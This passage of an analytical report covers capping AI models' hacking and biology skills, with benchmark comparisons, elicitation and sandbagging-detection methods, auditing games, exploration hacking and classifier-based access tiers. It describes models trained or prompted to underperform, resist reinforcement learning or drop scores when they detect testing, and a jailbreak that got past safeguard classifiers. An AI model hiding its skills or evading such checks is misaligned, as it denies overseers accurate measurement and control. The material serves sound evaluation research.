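| OSS-Fuzz, targets with any finding | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% | 99% |
| ExploitBench, average flags out of 16 | 5.56 | 10.14 | 10.80 | 87% |
| ExploitBench, complete exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 | 75% |
| Firefox, trials with a complete exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% | 55% |
| CyScenarioBench, challenges solved | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% | 41% |
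| OSS-Fuzz, complete exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 | 31% |

Anthropic concludes that Opus 5 is close to Mythos 5 at finding flaws and substantially behind at exploiting them. The OSS-Fuzz results fit this conclusion best, but they include only 17 complete exploits, 4 by Opus 5 and 13 by Mythos 5. Two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in twenty. The ExploitBench results fit less well, since Opus 5 wrote three quarters as many complete exploits as Mythos 5 and about 50 times as many as Opus 4.8.

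On Firefox, the models differ mainly in how often they complete an exploit. Opus 5 made at least partial progress in 87.2% of trials and Mythos 5 in 90.0%. Of the trials where each model made at least partial progress, Mythos 5 produced a complete exploit in 98%, Opus 5 in 60% and Opus 4.8 in 13%. The partial scores seem to measure the early steps of exploiting crashes, because the model is given the crashes at the start, though Anthropic takes these scores as evidence of skill at finding flaws.

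A 52.4% success rate also offers less protection than it appears to. If every attempt had an independent 52.4% chance of success, three attempts would produce at least one exploit 89% of the time, about as often as Mythos 5 succeeds in one attempt. Opus 4.8 would need 24 attempts to reach the same rate. Attempts at the same crash probably aren't independent, so these figures overstate how much retrying helps both Opus models, but they show how extra computation could narrow the gap.

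Another test, ExploitGym, suggests that extra time may help Mythos 5 more than Opus 5. In it, a model tries to turn 869 known vulnerabilities into exploits. The blogger thezvi points out in *Claude Opus 5* that Opus 5 came close to Mythos 5 with two hours per vulnerability but trailed it with six. Each model judged whether its own exploits had used the intended flaw, so small differences on this test are less reliable.

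### Simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, came to a different view of Opus 5, judging it similar to Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview in its ability to attack small company networks with weak security once it had access. The institute tested early versions of Opus 5 on three simulated computer networks, allowing 100 million tokens per attempt. Anthropic quoted the institute's findings word for word.

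Opus 5 completed the whole attack on a company network called The Last Ones in 8 of 10 attempts, comparable to both Mythos models. No model had completed all 23 steps on Doing Life, a similar network with basic defences such as antivirus software on every machine. Opus 5 reached step 22, one further than the best Mythos attempts, but completed fewer steps on average. It also failed to finish Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, though it averaged more steps there than Mythos 5.

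Anthropic and the institute can both be right, because they set different tasks. The institute's networks contain weaknesses that are common in real ones, such as outdated software, configuration errors and reused credentials. An attacker who finds a reused password may not need to write a difficult exploit. Getting through such a network takes many linked steps, and a model that plans well and keeps track of what it has learned can probably complete them without being the best at attacking a browser.

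The difference in tasks is only part of the explanation. CyScenarioBench also tests long attacks, and Opus 5 trailed Mythos 5 there by 13 points. Its simulated defences respond to the attacker, whereas the institute's networks only record what they detect. Two models can look equal on an easy network because both usually finish. Ten attempts are also a small sample, so 8 successes out of 10 are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%.

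The institute's finding matters for a cap because a model's weakness at browser exploits does little to protect a poorly defended network, and at breaking into such networks Opus 5 had reached about the level of the model it was supposed to stay below. The institute did give the models a starting point inside each network and included no human defenders, but it thought a larger token budget would probably have raised the scores.

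### Practice, size and general skill

The published results can't show how much of the remaining gap comes from the missing practice. Anthropic published no version of Opus 5 with cyber training to compare with the one it released. Mythos also appears to be a larger class of model, and thezvi treats it as one. On the Firefox test,

88.4 − 52.4 = 36 points = effect of practice + effect of size + other differences

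and nothing published divides the 36 points among these causes. In its comparison, Anthropic doesn't state how much cyber training Mythos 5 had, either. According to The Decoder, the UK institute sees cyberattack skills increasingly emerging as a by-product of general gains in programming and autonomy, without explicit training. It drew this conclusion from tests of Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. If the same is true of Mythos 5, its lead may owe little to practice that Opus 5 missed.

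Some evidence points to an effect of practice. Opus 5 matches or beats the Mythos 5 generation on many general tests, including some programming tests, so a general lack of ability wouldn't explain why it falls so far behind on Firefox exploits. But Opus 5 also trails Mythos 5 in biology research, and Anthropic mentioned no decision to withhold practice in biology when it announced Opus 5. Mythos 5 may lead in both areas because a larger model is better at the hardest specialised work.

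Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 make a cleaner comparison, because Anthropic says it withheld cyber tasks from both. Even so, the number of trials that produced a complete Firefox exploit rose from 22 of 250 with Opus 4.8 to 131 of 250 with Opus 5 two months later. The rate for Opus 4.7 was 1.2%, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8. Anthropic attributes the improvement in Opus 5 to its greater general ability. Opus 5 also more than doubled its predecessor's score on Frontier-Bench, a software engineering test.

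Hacking skill also seems to have depended on general ability in Sonnet 5, a less capable model from the same summer. Anthropic did not optimise it for hacking either, and it solved 3.3% of the CyScenarioBench challenges, compared with 24.4% for Opus 4.8 and 33.7% for Opus 5. Leaving out one kind of practice evidently doesn't hold a skill at a particular level.

A programmer who repairs a crash has to read unfamiliar code, work out what went wrong and test the explanation, and someone looking for a vulnerability does much the same. Few programmers, however, need to turn a crash into control over a program. Withholding cyber tasks could therefore have slowed Opus 5's progress at exploiting flaws while ordinary programming practice taught it to find them. A developer who also wanted to limit its ability to find flaws would probably have to accept a model that was worse at programming.

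A controlled comparison would give two copies of one pretrained model the same amount of further training. One copy would practise hacking among its other tasks, and the other would do extra programming instead. Both would then take the same tests with the same tools, time and number of attempts. The difference in their hacking scores would measure the effect of practice, and the difference in their programming scores would measure how withholding that practice affected programming skill. Anthropic would need to repeat the experiment with different random seeds, to see how much the results vary by chance, and at a second model size, to separate the effect of practice from that of size.

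Another useful test would be to train the unpractised copy on hacking tasks and count how many it needs to catch up. Greenblatt and colleagues found that reinforcement learning restored a locked skill fairly well when the model already succeeded some of the time. Opus 5 succeeds in half of the Firefox trials, so it would have plenty of good attempts to learn from. Anthropic has published no such test, and without one, the lower exploit scores are weak evidence that the missing skill would take a lot of training to teach.

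### Opus 5.5

Anthropic's next models soon passed the level that Opus 5 had fallen short of. In September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, which it found at least as good as Mythos 5 at cyber tasks and substantially better than Opus 5 on almost all of its tests. Opus 5.5 followed on 22 September. The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the model equals or beats both Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 on every cyber test in the card.

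The Japanese news article *Anthropic「Claude Opus 5.5」公開 GPT-6 Astra・Opus 5との性能比較、サイバー能力と安全対策を整理* (三村, 2026) reports CyScenarioBench scores of 67.6% for Opus 5.5, 61.7% for Mythos 5.1 and 53.0% for Opus 5. Opus 5 had scored 33.7% in July. Anthropic had presumably changed the set of challenges or the way it ran them. The 19-point difference between Opus 5's two scores is larger than the gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 in the July results. A cap stated as a score on this test would therefore mean little unless the developer also kept the test conditions constant.

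Anthropic's summary for Opus 5 described the model as "not specifically trained for cyber tasks". Its summary for Opus 5.5 contains no such statement. If Anthropic withheld cyber tasks again, general progress took an Opus model past Mythos 5.1 in the two months after Opus 5. If it didn't, it had stopped using this method to limit the skill. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) announced the model with the safeguards developed for the company's most capable systems. *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the cyber limits it reserved* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company extended the cyber limits of its best models to Sonnet 5.5 less than a week later.

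## Testing whether a cap holds

A model's best test score is only a lower bound on its skill, so testers need further experiments and arguments to support the claim that its skill does not exceed a cap.

### Lower and upper bounds

The cap has failed if the tester's best score is above it. If the score is below the cap, the tester still has to argue that nobody with the same access and budget could do much better.

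Tests sometimes greatly underestimate what a model can do. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a test in which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of memory flaws called buffer overflows. A cap at 10% would have looked safe after that test. Another group then gave the same model better scaffolding, the software that supplies it with tools and manages its work step by step. With it, the model exploited 71% of the flaws on the first attempt and all of them when it could retry.

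Barnett and Thiergart conclude that behavioural tests can't establish upper bounds on a model's skill. They allow a limited exception for misuse of existing models, where a model's failure on a test is informative if the testers are better than any likely attacker at bringing out the skill. Testers can have advantages such as a version of the model without safety training or permission to fine-tune it. If a tester fine-tunes a model and still can't get it to score above 40%, that is good evidence that customers who can only send it prompts won't either. Testers lose most of this advantage if someone steals or publishes the weights, because attackers can then fine-tune the model too.

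*Safety Cases* (2024) sets out the full argument from failed tests to safety, which it calls an inability argument. Testers choose proxy tasks that a model would have to manage before it could do the real harm, and show that the model fails them even after fine-tuning. They must also show that fine-tuning reliably brings out the skill, that the model won't acquire the skill later while in use, and that the testers are about as good as the model's users at thinking of harmful strategies. A test result supports only the claim that the model failed, so the other premises need separate evidence. Most of this section's experiments examine whether fine-tuning and similar methods reliably bring out a skill.

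### Bringing out the best performance

A serious test starts with refusals and safeguard classifiers switched off, as in Anthropic's hacking tests of Opus 5, because otherwise a refusal counts as a wrong answer. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored zero on one set of long biology questions because it declined to answer. After further training, which included rewards for complying, it scored above the human expert baseline.

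The tester then gives the model tools, well-designed prompts and enough computation. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists further techniques, including generating several answers and choosing the best, and having copies of a model criticise each other. The institute cites research in which such techniques improved performance about as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training computation. Its checklist also includes setting a proper baseline, running a pilot study and reporting methods that failed.

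The next test is to fine-tune the model on good demonstrations of the task. In Greenblatt and colleagues' experiments, a few demonstrations were often enough to unlock password-locked models. But a demonstration teaches one way of doing a task, which may not be the model's best. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* points out that a model might do better with inhuman strategies than by imitating people. Barnett and Thiergart add that nobody can write demonstrations of an attack that no human has thought of.

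Reinforcement learning can get past this limit on tasks where answers can be checked, because it rewards any approach that produces a correct answer. It only works if the model already succeeds occasionally, so it makes sense to fine-tune on demonstrations first.

A tester can check the whole procedure by running it on a second model with a known hidden skill, such as a password-locked model. If that model scores 70% with the password but still scores only 20% without it after the procedure, then the procedure's failure to improve the model under test is only weak evidence that the cap holds.

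### Plotting score against budget

A single score also depends on when the tester stopped paying for computation. In this invented example, a developer claims that two models are capped at 40%, and a tester gives each of them four budgets:

| Tokens allowed per task | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 22% | 11% |
| 1 million | 31% | 19% |
| 10 million | 34% | 27% |
| 100 million | 35% | 35% |

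Both models score 35% at the largest token budget. Model A's gains shrink by two thirds with each tenfold increase in tokens. If they kept shrinking at that rate, its score would never go above 35.5%, so its plateau is evidence that the cap holds. Model B gains eight points with every tenfold increase. On that trend it would reach 43% at a billion tokens, and the developer could claim only that the cap holds for people who use fewer tokens than that.

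The tester needs many tasks to tell a plateau from a slow rise. A score of 35% has a standard error of almost five points with 100 tasks and about 1.5 points with 1,000. A plateau also applies only to the method that produced it. With its old scaffolding, GPT-4 Turbo might have levelled off at a low score whatever the budget, and the new scaffolding would still have raised that score. The curve should therefore show the best result from any method at each budget.

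METR (2026), which tests AI models, makes the same distinction in general terms. A raw score is good enough when more spending barely changes it, but the measure has to take the budget into account when more spending raises the score a lot. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, Brown also argues for replacing single scores with curves of performance against computation.

Current models often behave more like Model B. The UK institute found in *More compute, more capability* that raising the limit on computation changed the measured skill of AI agents and how fast the best models seemed to be improving. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* reports that the study covered seven benchmarks and that success rates rose by up to 25%. Newer models gained more from large compute budgets than older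 ones, so a budget large enough for last year's model to reach its plateau may be much too small for this year's.

Long runs are expensive, but extrapolating from short ones can miss tasks on which a cap fails. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* compares a full evaluation, with five runs on each of 107 tasks at 50 million tokens per run, with a statistical fit to 20 runs stopped at one million tokens. The small sample was enough to tell successive generations of models apart. But new models also solved tasks that earlier ones had not, and it was hard to predict which tasks those would be.

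### Comparing methods on hidden skills

In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues hid a skill in several models and compared ways of recovering it. They gave some models ordinary password locks and others a more durable lock built with circuit breaking, which disrupted the model's activations unless the password was present. To recover the skill, they tried prompting, altering the activations, training against refusals, and fine-tuning on correct answers.

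On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the skill from both kinds of lock, while altering the activations did not. On a programming task, only fine-tuning recovered it from the circuit-broken models, so a tester who relied on prompts would have missed it there. Hofstätter and colleagues recommend fine-tuning whenever a tester can do it.

A later experiment with the same two kinds of lock gave a less clear ranking. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) tested locked versions of two Mistral models, one a plain text predictor (base) and the other trained to follow instructions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers after each method. Results for methods that change the weights are averages over five trials.

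| Method | Password lock, base | Password lock, instruction-trained | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruction-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Supplying the start of the answer | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| Fine-tuning all parameters | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |
| Fine-tuning a small add-on | 39.2 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 34.0 |
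| Adjusting selected attention heads | 52.3 | 51.6 | 57.1 | 39.2 |

No method was best on every model. Worked examples did well on both password-locked models, where full fine-tuning did badly, but they recovered little from the circuit-broken base model, where fine-tuning succeeded. Fine-tuning results also varied widely between trials, by about 17 points for the password-locked base model. The poor averages may therefore reflect the particular training set-up more than any limit of fine-tuning, which had worked well on Greenblatt and colleagues' locks.

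The last row shows the researchers' own method. They recorded how the outputs of a model's attention heads varied together when it was answering properly and when it was underperforming. Heads that had worked as a group became less closely linked during underperformance. The researchers picked the heads that had lost the most links within their group, switched them off, and trained a small correction in their place. This gave steadier results than fine-tuning, but on three of the four models a simple prompt did nearly as well or better.

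For the purpose of a cap, the circuit-broken base model is a 61% model, even though worked examples left it at 27%.

### Adding noise to the parameters

Tice and colleagues proposed a test in 2024 that needs neither demonstrations nor a way to train the model. The tester adds small random numbers to a model's parameters and measures its score again. A higher score is a sign of hidden skill, because this noise should rarely improve a model that is already performing at its full ability. If a model is underperforming, the noise may disrupt whatever holds it back before it destroys the skill itself. The score would then rise before it falls as the tester adds more noise.

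Later researchers have reproduced the effect in some models and not in others. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, measured

improvement ratio = best score at any noise level / score without noise

For models told in the prompt to underperform, the ratio was typically about 2. For two models trained to underperform, it averaged only 1.09 on tasks where they were holding back and 1.04 on tasks where they performed well. The difference was statistically significant but too small and inconsistent to be of much use.

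Chance alone can produce ratios of this size. Suppose a model's true score is 50% at every noise level, and the tester measures it at ten levels with a standard error of five points each time. The highest of the ten scores will average about 58%, which gives a ratio of about 1.15. Repeating the measurements reduces this error but makes the test expensive.

Noise also failed on the Mistral models. Niyigaba and colleagues measured scores of about 16% on the two password-locked versions and almost zero on the circuit-broken ones. Noise worked better in *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026), where a model had learned to reason its way to bad answers. When the model was underperforming on programming tasks, moderate noise temporarily raised its score. When it was not underperforming, the noise only lowered its score.

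Adding noise seems to reveal hidden skill best in models that are following an instruction or a plan to do badly, and worst in models trained to imitate a weaker one, which is the more likely way for a developer to cap skill. If a model's score rises under noise, that is a good reason to keep looking for hidden skill, but the lack of a rise is very little evidence of whether a cap holds.

### The auditing games

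Taylor and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, tested whether auditors could tell a capped model from a weak one. A red team prepared five models, some of which it had trained to underperform unless a password was present. A blue team received the models and their test results, and had to identify which models were underperforming and on which tasks. It could compare the five models with Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that it knew had not been trained to underperform.

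The red team trained its two underperforming models, Cedar and Oak, to imitate that same small model. Cedar did badly on many tasks, and Oak only on hacking exercises. Oak's password was a change in the indentation of its tool descriptions. The red team also gave two of the honest models odd habits, such as double negatives or sudden changes of language, to attract suspicion.

In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts, and train probes to look for signs of deception in the models' activations. In the second phase, it had 80 more person-hours and could also fine-tune the models. The table shows the team's confidence that each model was underperforming. A classification counted as correct if this confidence was at least 90% for an underperforming model or at most 50% for an honest one.

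| Model | What it really was | First phase | With fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Underperforming on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Underperforming on hacking exercises | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, with double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest, with changes of language | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest, the small model with useless layers added | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Guessing would have averaged two and a half. The team had done better in a trial game with simpler models, where it caught one of two underperformers and flagged none of the others. In the main game, it said it was 95% sure that Yew was underperforming, because it expected such a large model to do better. It probably overstated its confidence somewhat, since the rules rewarded high numbers.

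Reading a capped model's answers is therefore a poor way to find the cap, at least when its builders trained it to copy a real weaker model. Cedar's mistakes looked like a small model's. The probes pointed to Cedar, but the double negatives also triggered them, and the blue team didn't trust the readings enough to act on them.

Fine-tuning measured skill much better than it detected deceit. Training on one correct demonstration of a task restored both underperforming models to full performance on that task. The blue team ran out of time before trying this on Oak's hacking exercises, and the researchers did it afterwards. The same training also raised honest models' scores on some tasks, by 10 points for Baobab on difficult science questions, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been holding back.

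If one demonstration takes a model past the cap, the cap has failed, whether the model was hiding the skill or hadn't been shown how to use it. A tester who only wants to know if the cap holds doesn't need to find out which. Oak illustrates the difference, since its password raised its score on the hacking exercises by 13 points, while a single demonstration raised it by about 35.

The demonstration has to come from the capped task. A science demonstration raised Cedar's hacking score by 17 points, but demonstrations from other tasks barely raised Oak's. Training the models not to refuse recovered no hidden skill from either, although it had worked on some earlier locks. A tester who has demonstrations only of neighbouring tasks may therefore miss a narrow cap, even though the same test would break a broad one.

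These were all password locks, which may be easier to undo than other kinds of underperformance, and Cedar and Oak both came from the same Llama model. With so few models and a single blue team, the detection rates are weak evidence of how often auditors would succeed in general.

### Testing gpt-oss before its release

OpenAI had to assess a cap of this kind before it published the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025. Under its policy, a model poses a "High" risk in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The company wanted to know whether someone could fine-tune gpt-oss to reach that level, or the equivalent level in hacking. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's own attempts to do so.

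OpenAI's researchers imagined an adversary who had technical expertise, good training software and millions of dollars for computing time, but who could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They used reinforcement learning to train gpt-oss to stop refusing requests, which brought refusals close to zero without lowering its general ability. They then trained one version on biology questions with a web browser, and another on 264 hacking exercises with a command line and a browser.

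The researchers mainly compared gpt-oss with OpenAI's o3, which the company had already judged to be below the High level. They also compared it with three open-weight models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

In biology, the trained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of the company's tests and did worse on the others. On tests by SecureBio, an outside non-profit, it did about as well as o3. It was generally the strongest open-weight model, but on most of the tests another open model already came close to the released version of gpt-oss.

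The hacking training raised scores on professional-level exercises by less than the margin of error, and gpt-oss stayed below o3. Neither model completed any of the simulated networks without hints. Wallace and colleagues found that most failures came from weak general skills, such as managing time and using tools, which the model had already practised at length. Fine-tuning on successful examples and sampling several possible actions at each step added no more than four points.

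Two of their experiments show the plateau and the rising line. On two biology tests, taking the most common answer from many copies of the model did not improve the score. On the hacking exercises, the share that the model solved at least once kept rising with more attempts, and a fitted curve suggested that 367 attempts per exercise would bring that share to 75%. An attacker could make that many attempts on a private copy of a program, but would probably attract attention doing so on someone else's live system. Whether a cap on this skill holds would therefore depend on whether the attacker can work on a private copy.

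According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model had not reached the High level in either field. OpenAI then released it.

This was a much more demanding test than checking whether the released version refuses harmful requests. Its weakest point is the comparison with other open models, because the researchers did not give those models the same training and so underestimated what they could do. That made gpt-oss look further ahead than it was, which errs on the side of caution by overstating how much risk its release adds. But if developers accept each release because it is only slightly better than the last, a series of releases could reach a dangerous level without any single one seeming important, as Wallace and colleagues warn.

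They also acknowledge that their training data was small and their scaffolding simple, and that someone might gain more by putting back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of pretraining. They did not test this, so how much training it would take to relearn the skill is unknown. Published weights stay available indefinitely, so the premise that a model won't acquire the skill while it is in use has to hold for every training method invented later.

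Jang and colleagues criticise the reliance on reinforcement learning. A model that recognised such a test, they argue, could keep its skill hidden throughout.

### Exploration hacking

*Exploration hacking* is when a model deliberately changes what it tries during reinforcement learning in order to influence what it learns. Jang and colleagues use the term for a model that rarely produces the rewarded behaviour although it could.

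One common form of this training, GRPO, makes the weakness easy to see. The model answers each question several times, and each answer gets the score

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the rewards

Training makes answers more likely when their rewards are above their group's average. If every answer in the group is wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing about the task. With eight attempts per group, about a third of groups contain a success if each attempt has a 5% chance of succeeding, but fewer than one in 1,000 do if the chance is one in 10,000. At the lower rate, the reward curve stays flat, as it would for a model that lacked the skill.

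In a 2025 workshop paper, Braun, Jang and colleagues reported models that resisted reinforcement learning on hazardous biology questions. The 2026 study extended this work to programming and to biology with a search tool, using the 14-billion-parameter model Qwen3-14B.

Whether reinforcement learning could raise a model's score depended more on how the model underperformed than on how consistently it did so. One version had learned to choose wrong answers on a four-choice biology test, and reinforcement learning raised its score from 25% to over 50%. Another had learned to always pick the shortest answer, and its score stayed flat, even though it followed its rule only 80% of the time, compared with 95% for the first. A model that picks any of three wrong answers varies between attempts and sometimes picks the right one. Always picking the shortest produces nearly the same answer every time,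 so rewards hardly differ within a group of attempts and training has little to reinforce.

Some versions resisted training only when there were signs of a test. One passed about 65% of checks on programming tasks, but about 20% when the code mentioned a tool that safety testers often use. A version strongly trained to do this stayed near that lower score through reinforcement learning, while a more weakly trained version doubled or tripled its score. On the biology questions with a search tool, the model learned normally in ordinary conditions, but its accuracy fell under test conditions even though training rewarded accuracy.

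Fine-tuning on good examples quickly reversed all of this. Ten steps restored the biology score. The strongly locked programming model recovered within about 100 steps, using examples from a smaller model that were filtered to keep those that worked. Training on tests that give partial credit was also harder to resist, because different attempts then earn different rewards.

Jang and colleagues trained these models to resist. They found little sign that leading models resist when told only that they are in training, but some did when the prompt supplied a motive and a strategy. In the most heavily prompted condition, Gemini 3.0 Pro's accuracy fell by about 58 percentage points and Claude Sonnet 4.5's by about 45. For most models, though, concealing the skill or avoiding harm was a more common reason for underperforming than avoiding training. When 12 models had to discover the facts about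 their training by reading files, a judge model labelled 18% to 23% of responses as exploration hacking.

Nothing suggests that gpt-oss deliberately avoided success. Its biology scores rose considerably during training, and a separate attempt to improve its hacking with demonstrations also failed. But a flat curve from reinforcement learning alone doesn't show that a cap holds, because the model may be avoiding success on purpose, or a developer's lock may have made success too rare to learn from. The tester should first fine-tune the model on demonstrations, then check whether reinforcement learning still gives a flat curve.

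### What a report of a cap should contain

A useful report states what access the testers had, what they spent, which methods they tried and which worked best. It should give the score at each budget, so that a reader can see if it was still rising, and the spread between repeated runs. It should also give the relearning cost as a ratio:

relearning ratio = training needed by the capped model / training needed by a model that never had the skill

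Both models must reach the same score, and the tester should use whichever method found needs the least training for each. A ratio near 1 indicates that the skill was removed, and a ratio near 0 indicates that it was suppressed. In the Wikipedia experiment on data filtering, a model unlearned with RMU caught up after 13 million tokens of biology and the strictly filtered model after 92 million, a ratio of 0.14.

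An entry for an imaginary model capped at 40% on hacking tasks might read as follows. The testers had access to the model's weights, switched off all safeguards and spent $200,000. The best of their six methods, fine-tuning on 500 expert solutions followed by reinforcement learning, scored 35% on 1,000 tasks. The last tenfold increase in computation added one percentage point. Raising the score to 60% took 80 million tokens of further training, compared with 90 million for a model of the same size that had never been trained on the subject.

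Few developers will have that second model. They could measure the ratio on smaller models built the same way and say so, or they could report how many tokens and how much money relearning took and leave the ratio blank.

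## Access tiers built on one model

A developer who keeps a model's weights private can control who uses the model without changing its skill. Anthropic has sold its strongest models this way since June 2026. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5, but only approved organisations can use Claude Mythos 5, which has the same parameters. The two models differ in the safeguard classifiers, separate AI systems that look for requests on certain subjects. When Fable 5's classifiers flag a request, a less capable Claude model answers it.

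### The path of a request

Suppose a customer asks Fable 5 about a program that keeps crashing. As the model processes the request, a probe checks its activations for signs of hacking. The model computes these activations anyway, so the probe adds little computation and can run on all traffic. If the probe flags the request, a second classifier checks the exchange. If that classifier also flags it, the fallback model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead.

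Using two stages reduces both compute and false alarms. Suppose 1,000 of a million requests are harmful. The probe flags 990 of the harmful requests and 49,950 (5%) of the harmless ones. The 10 harmful requests it misses never reach the second classifier. The second classifier confirms 98% of the flagged harmful requests and clears 90% of the flagged harmless ones. The system therefore diverts 970 harmful requests (97%) and 4,995 harmless ones (0.5%) to Opus 4.8, so about five out of six diverted requests are harmless.

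According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company deliberately accepts many false alarms by having its classifiers flag requests that are probably harmless, so that someone who narrowly evades them is likely to get help only with routine work. Anthropic made this safety margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It also trains the model to refuse dangerous requests. By default, it keeps Fable and Mythos conversations for 30 days to look for attacks spread over many requests, though it has exempted some customers since the launch.

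Anthropic's own apps switch to Opus automatically and notify the customer. Developers who use Fable 5 through its API get a refusal with a reason, unless they have turned on the fallback to Opus.

### The fallback model sets the cap

When a request is diverted, the customer gets the fallback model's skill. Anthropic found that Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8, the fallback model, on cyber tests, as the design should ensure. In other tests, the classifiers blocked requests without passing them to Opus 4.8, and Anthropic reported that Fable 5 then made no progress. Nobody was trying to evade the classifiers in those tests.

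With a fallback, a developer picks a model whose scores it already knows instead of weakening one. The cap is close to the intended level as long as the classifiers work. But the developer can choose only among the models it has, and a model with the right hacking skill may have too much or too little skill in biology.

The cap also changes whenever the developer replaces the fallback model. At launch, Anthropic said flagged requests would fall back to the most recent Opus model. By August 7, flagged biology requests were going to Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). A customer whose biology question was diverted could therefore get better help than in June, although Fable 5 had not changed. Flagged cyber requests still went to Opus 4.8 in November. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 5 wrote complete Firefox exploits about six times as often as Opus 4.8,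 so switching the cyber fallback to Opus 5 could have raised that cap considerably.

Anthropic can also raise the cap by changing what the classifiers look for. The next version, Fable 5.1, came out in September, and Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced that customers could now use the model to find software vulnerabilities, though not to develop exploits for them. The cap on finding flaws in source code rose from Opus 4.8's level to Fable 5.1's own.

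### Tiers with different safeguards lifted

Anthropic first gave Mythos 5 to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that defend important software, and lifted the cyber safeguards for them. It also planned a tier for biomedical researchers that would lift the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cyber ones. Each group would have access that the other lacked. Turning each set of safeguards on or off gives four combinations, as with two removable modules, but the model's parameters stay the same in all four.

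Some customers get the unrestricted model's results without being able to prompt it. Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code for vulnerabilities, runs on Mythos. Business customers can use Claude Security without joining the access programme for security teams (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). They receive a list of flaws in their own code, which is much less useful to an attacker than a model that follows instructions.

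Anthropic originally planned a different kind of limit for customers who used Fable 5 to develop competing language models. Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, quotes the first version of the system card. Fable 5 would have answered these requests itself, but altered prompts, steering vectors (directions added to its activations) or light fine-tuning would have made it less effective. Anthropic would not have told the user. It expected the limit to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

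Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic dropped the covert limits a day after the launch, after researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage". It replaced them with a visible fallback to an Opus model. One advantage of a hidden cap is that people who don't know they have hit it won't look for a way around it. But customers and outside testers who got a poor answer would not have known whether the problem was too hard for the model or Anthropic had interfered.

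### Suspension and return

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. The US government then learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code that demonstrated how to exploit the flaw.

On June 12 the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company couldn't reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the order as an escalation in the use of export controls on AI models.

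Anthropic complied but objected. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the letter gave no details of the security concern, and that recalling models over a narrow bypass would stop nearly all new releases if the government applied the same standard to every developer. Anthropic later tested other models on the flaws described in Amazon's report. Several less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them, and every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

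If these tests are right, the bypass evaded the classifiers without showing any skill above the cap. A request that should have gone to Opus 4.8 went to Fable 5, which did something Opus 4.8 could also do. That is somewhat reassuring, but only about the flaws in the report. Someone who gets past the classifiers reaches a stronger model, and easy examples are little evidence of what it would do with harder ones. Anthropic's published account doesn't include a test of the same technique on harder tasks.

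The government approved access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new classifier. Anthropic said the classifier was over 99% successful against the technique in Amazon's report, a figure repeated in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

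The 99% figure is for one technique and can't be used as an estimate of how often the classifiers stop jailbreaks in general. The risk also depends on how many attempts a person can make. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. But attempts with the same technique probably aren't independent, and Anthropic can close an account that repeatedly triggers its classifiers. Anthropic also says the few answers that get through may not contain enough detail to help an attacker.

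### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

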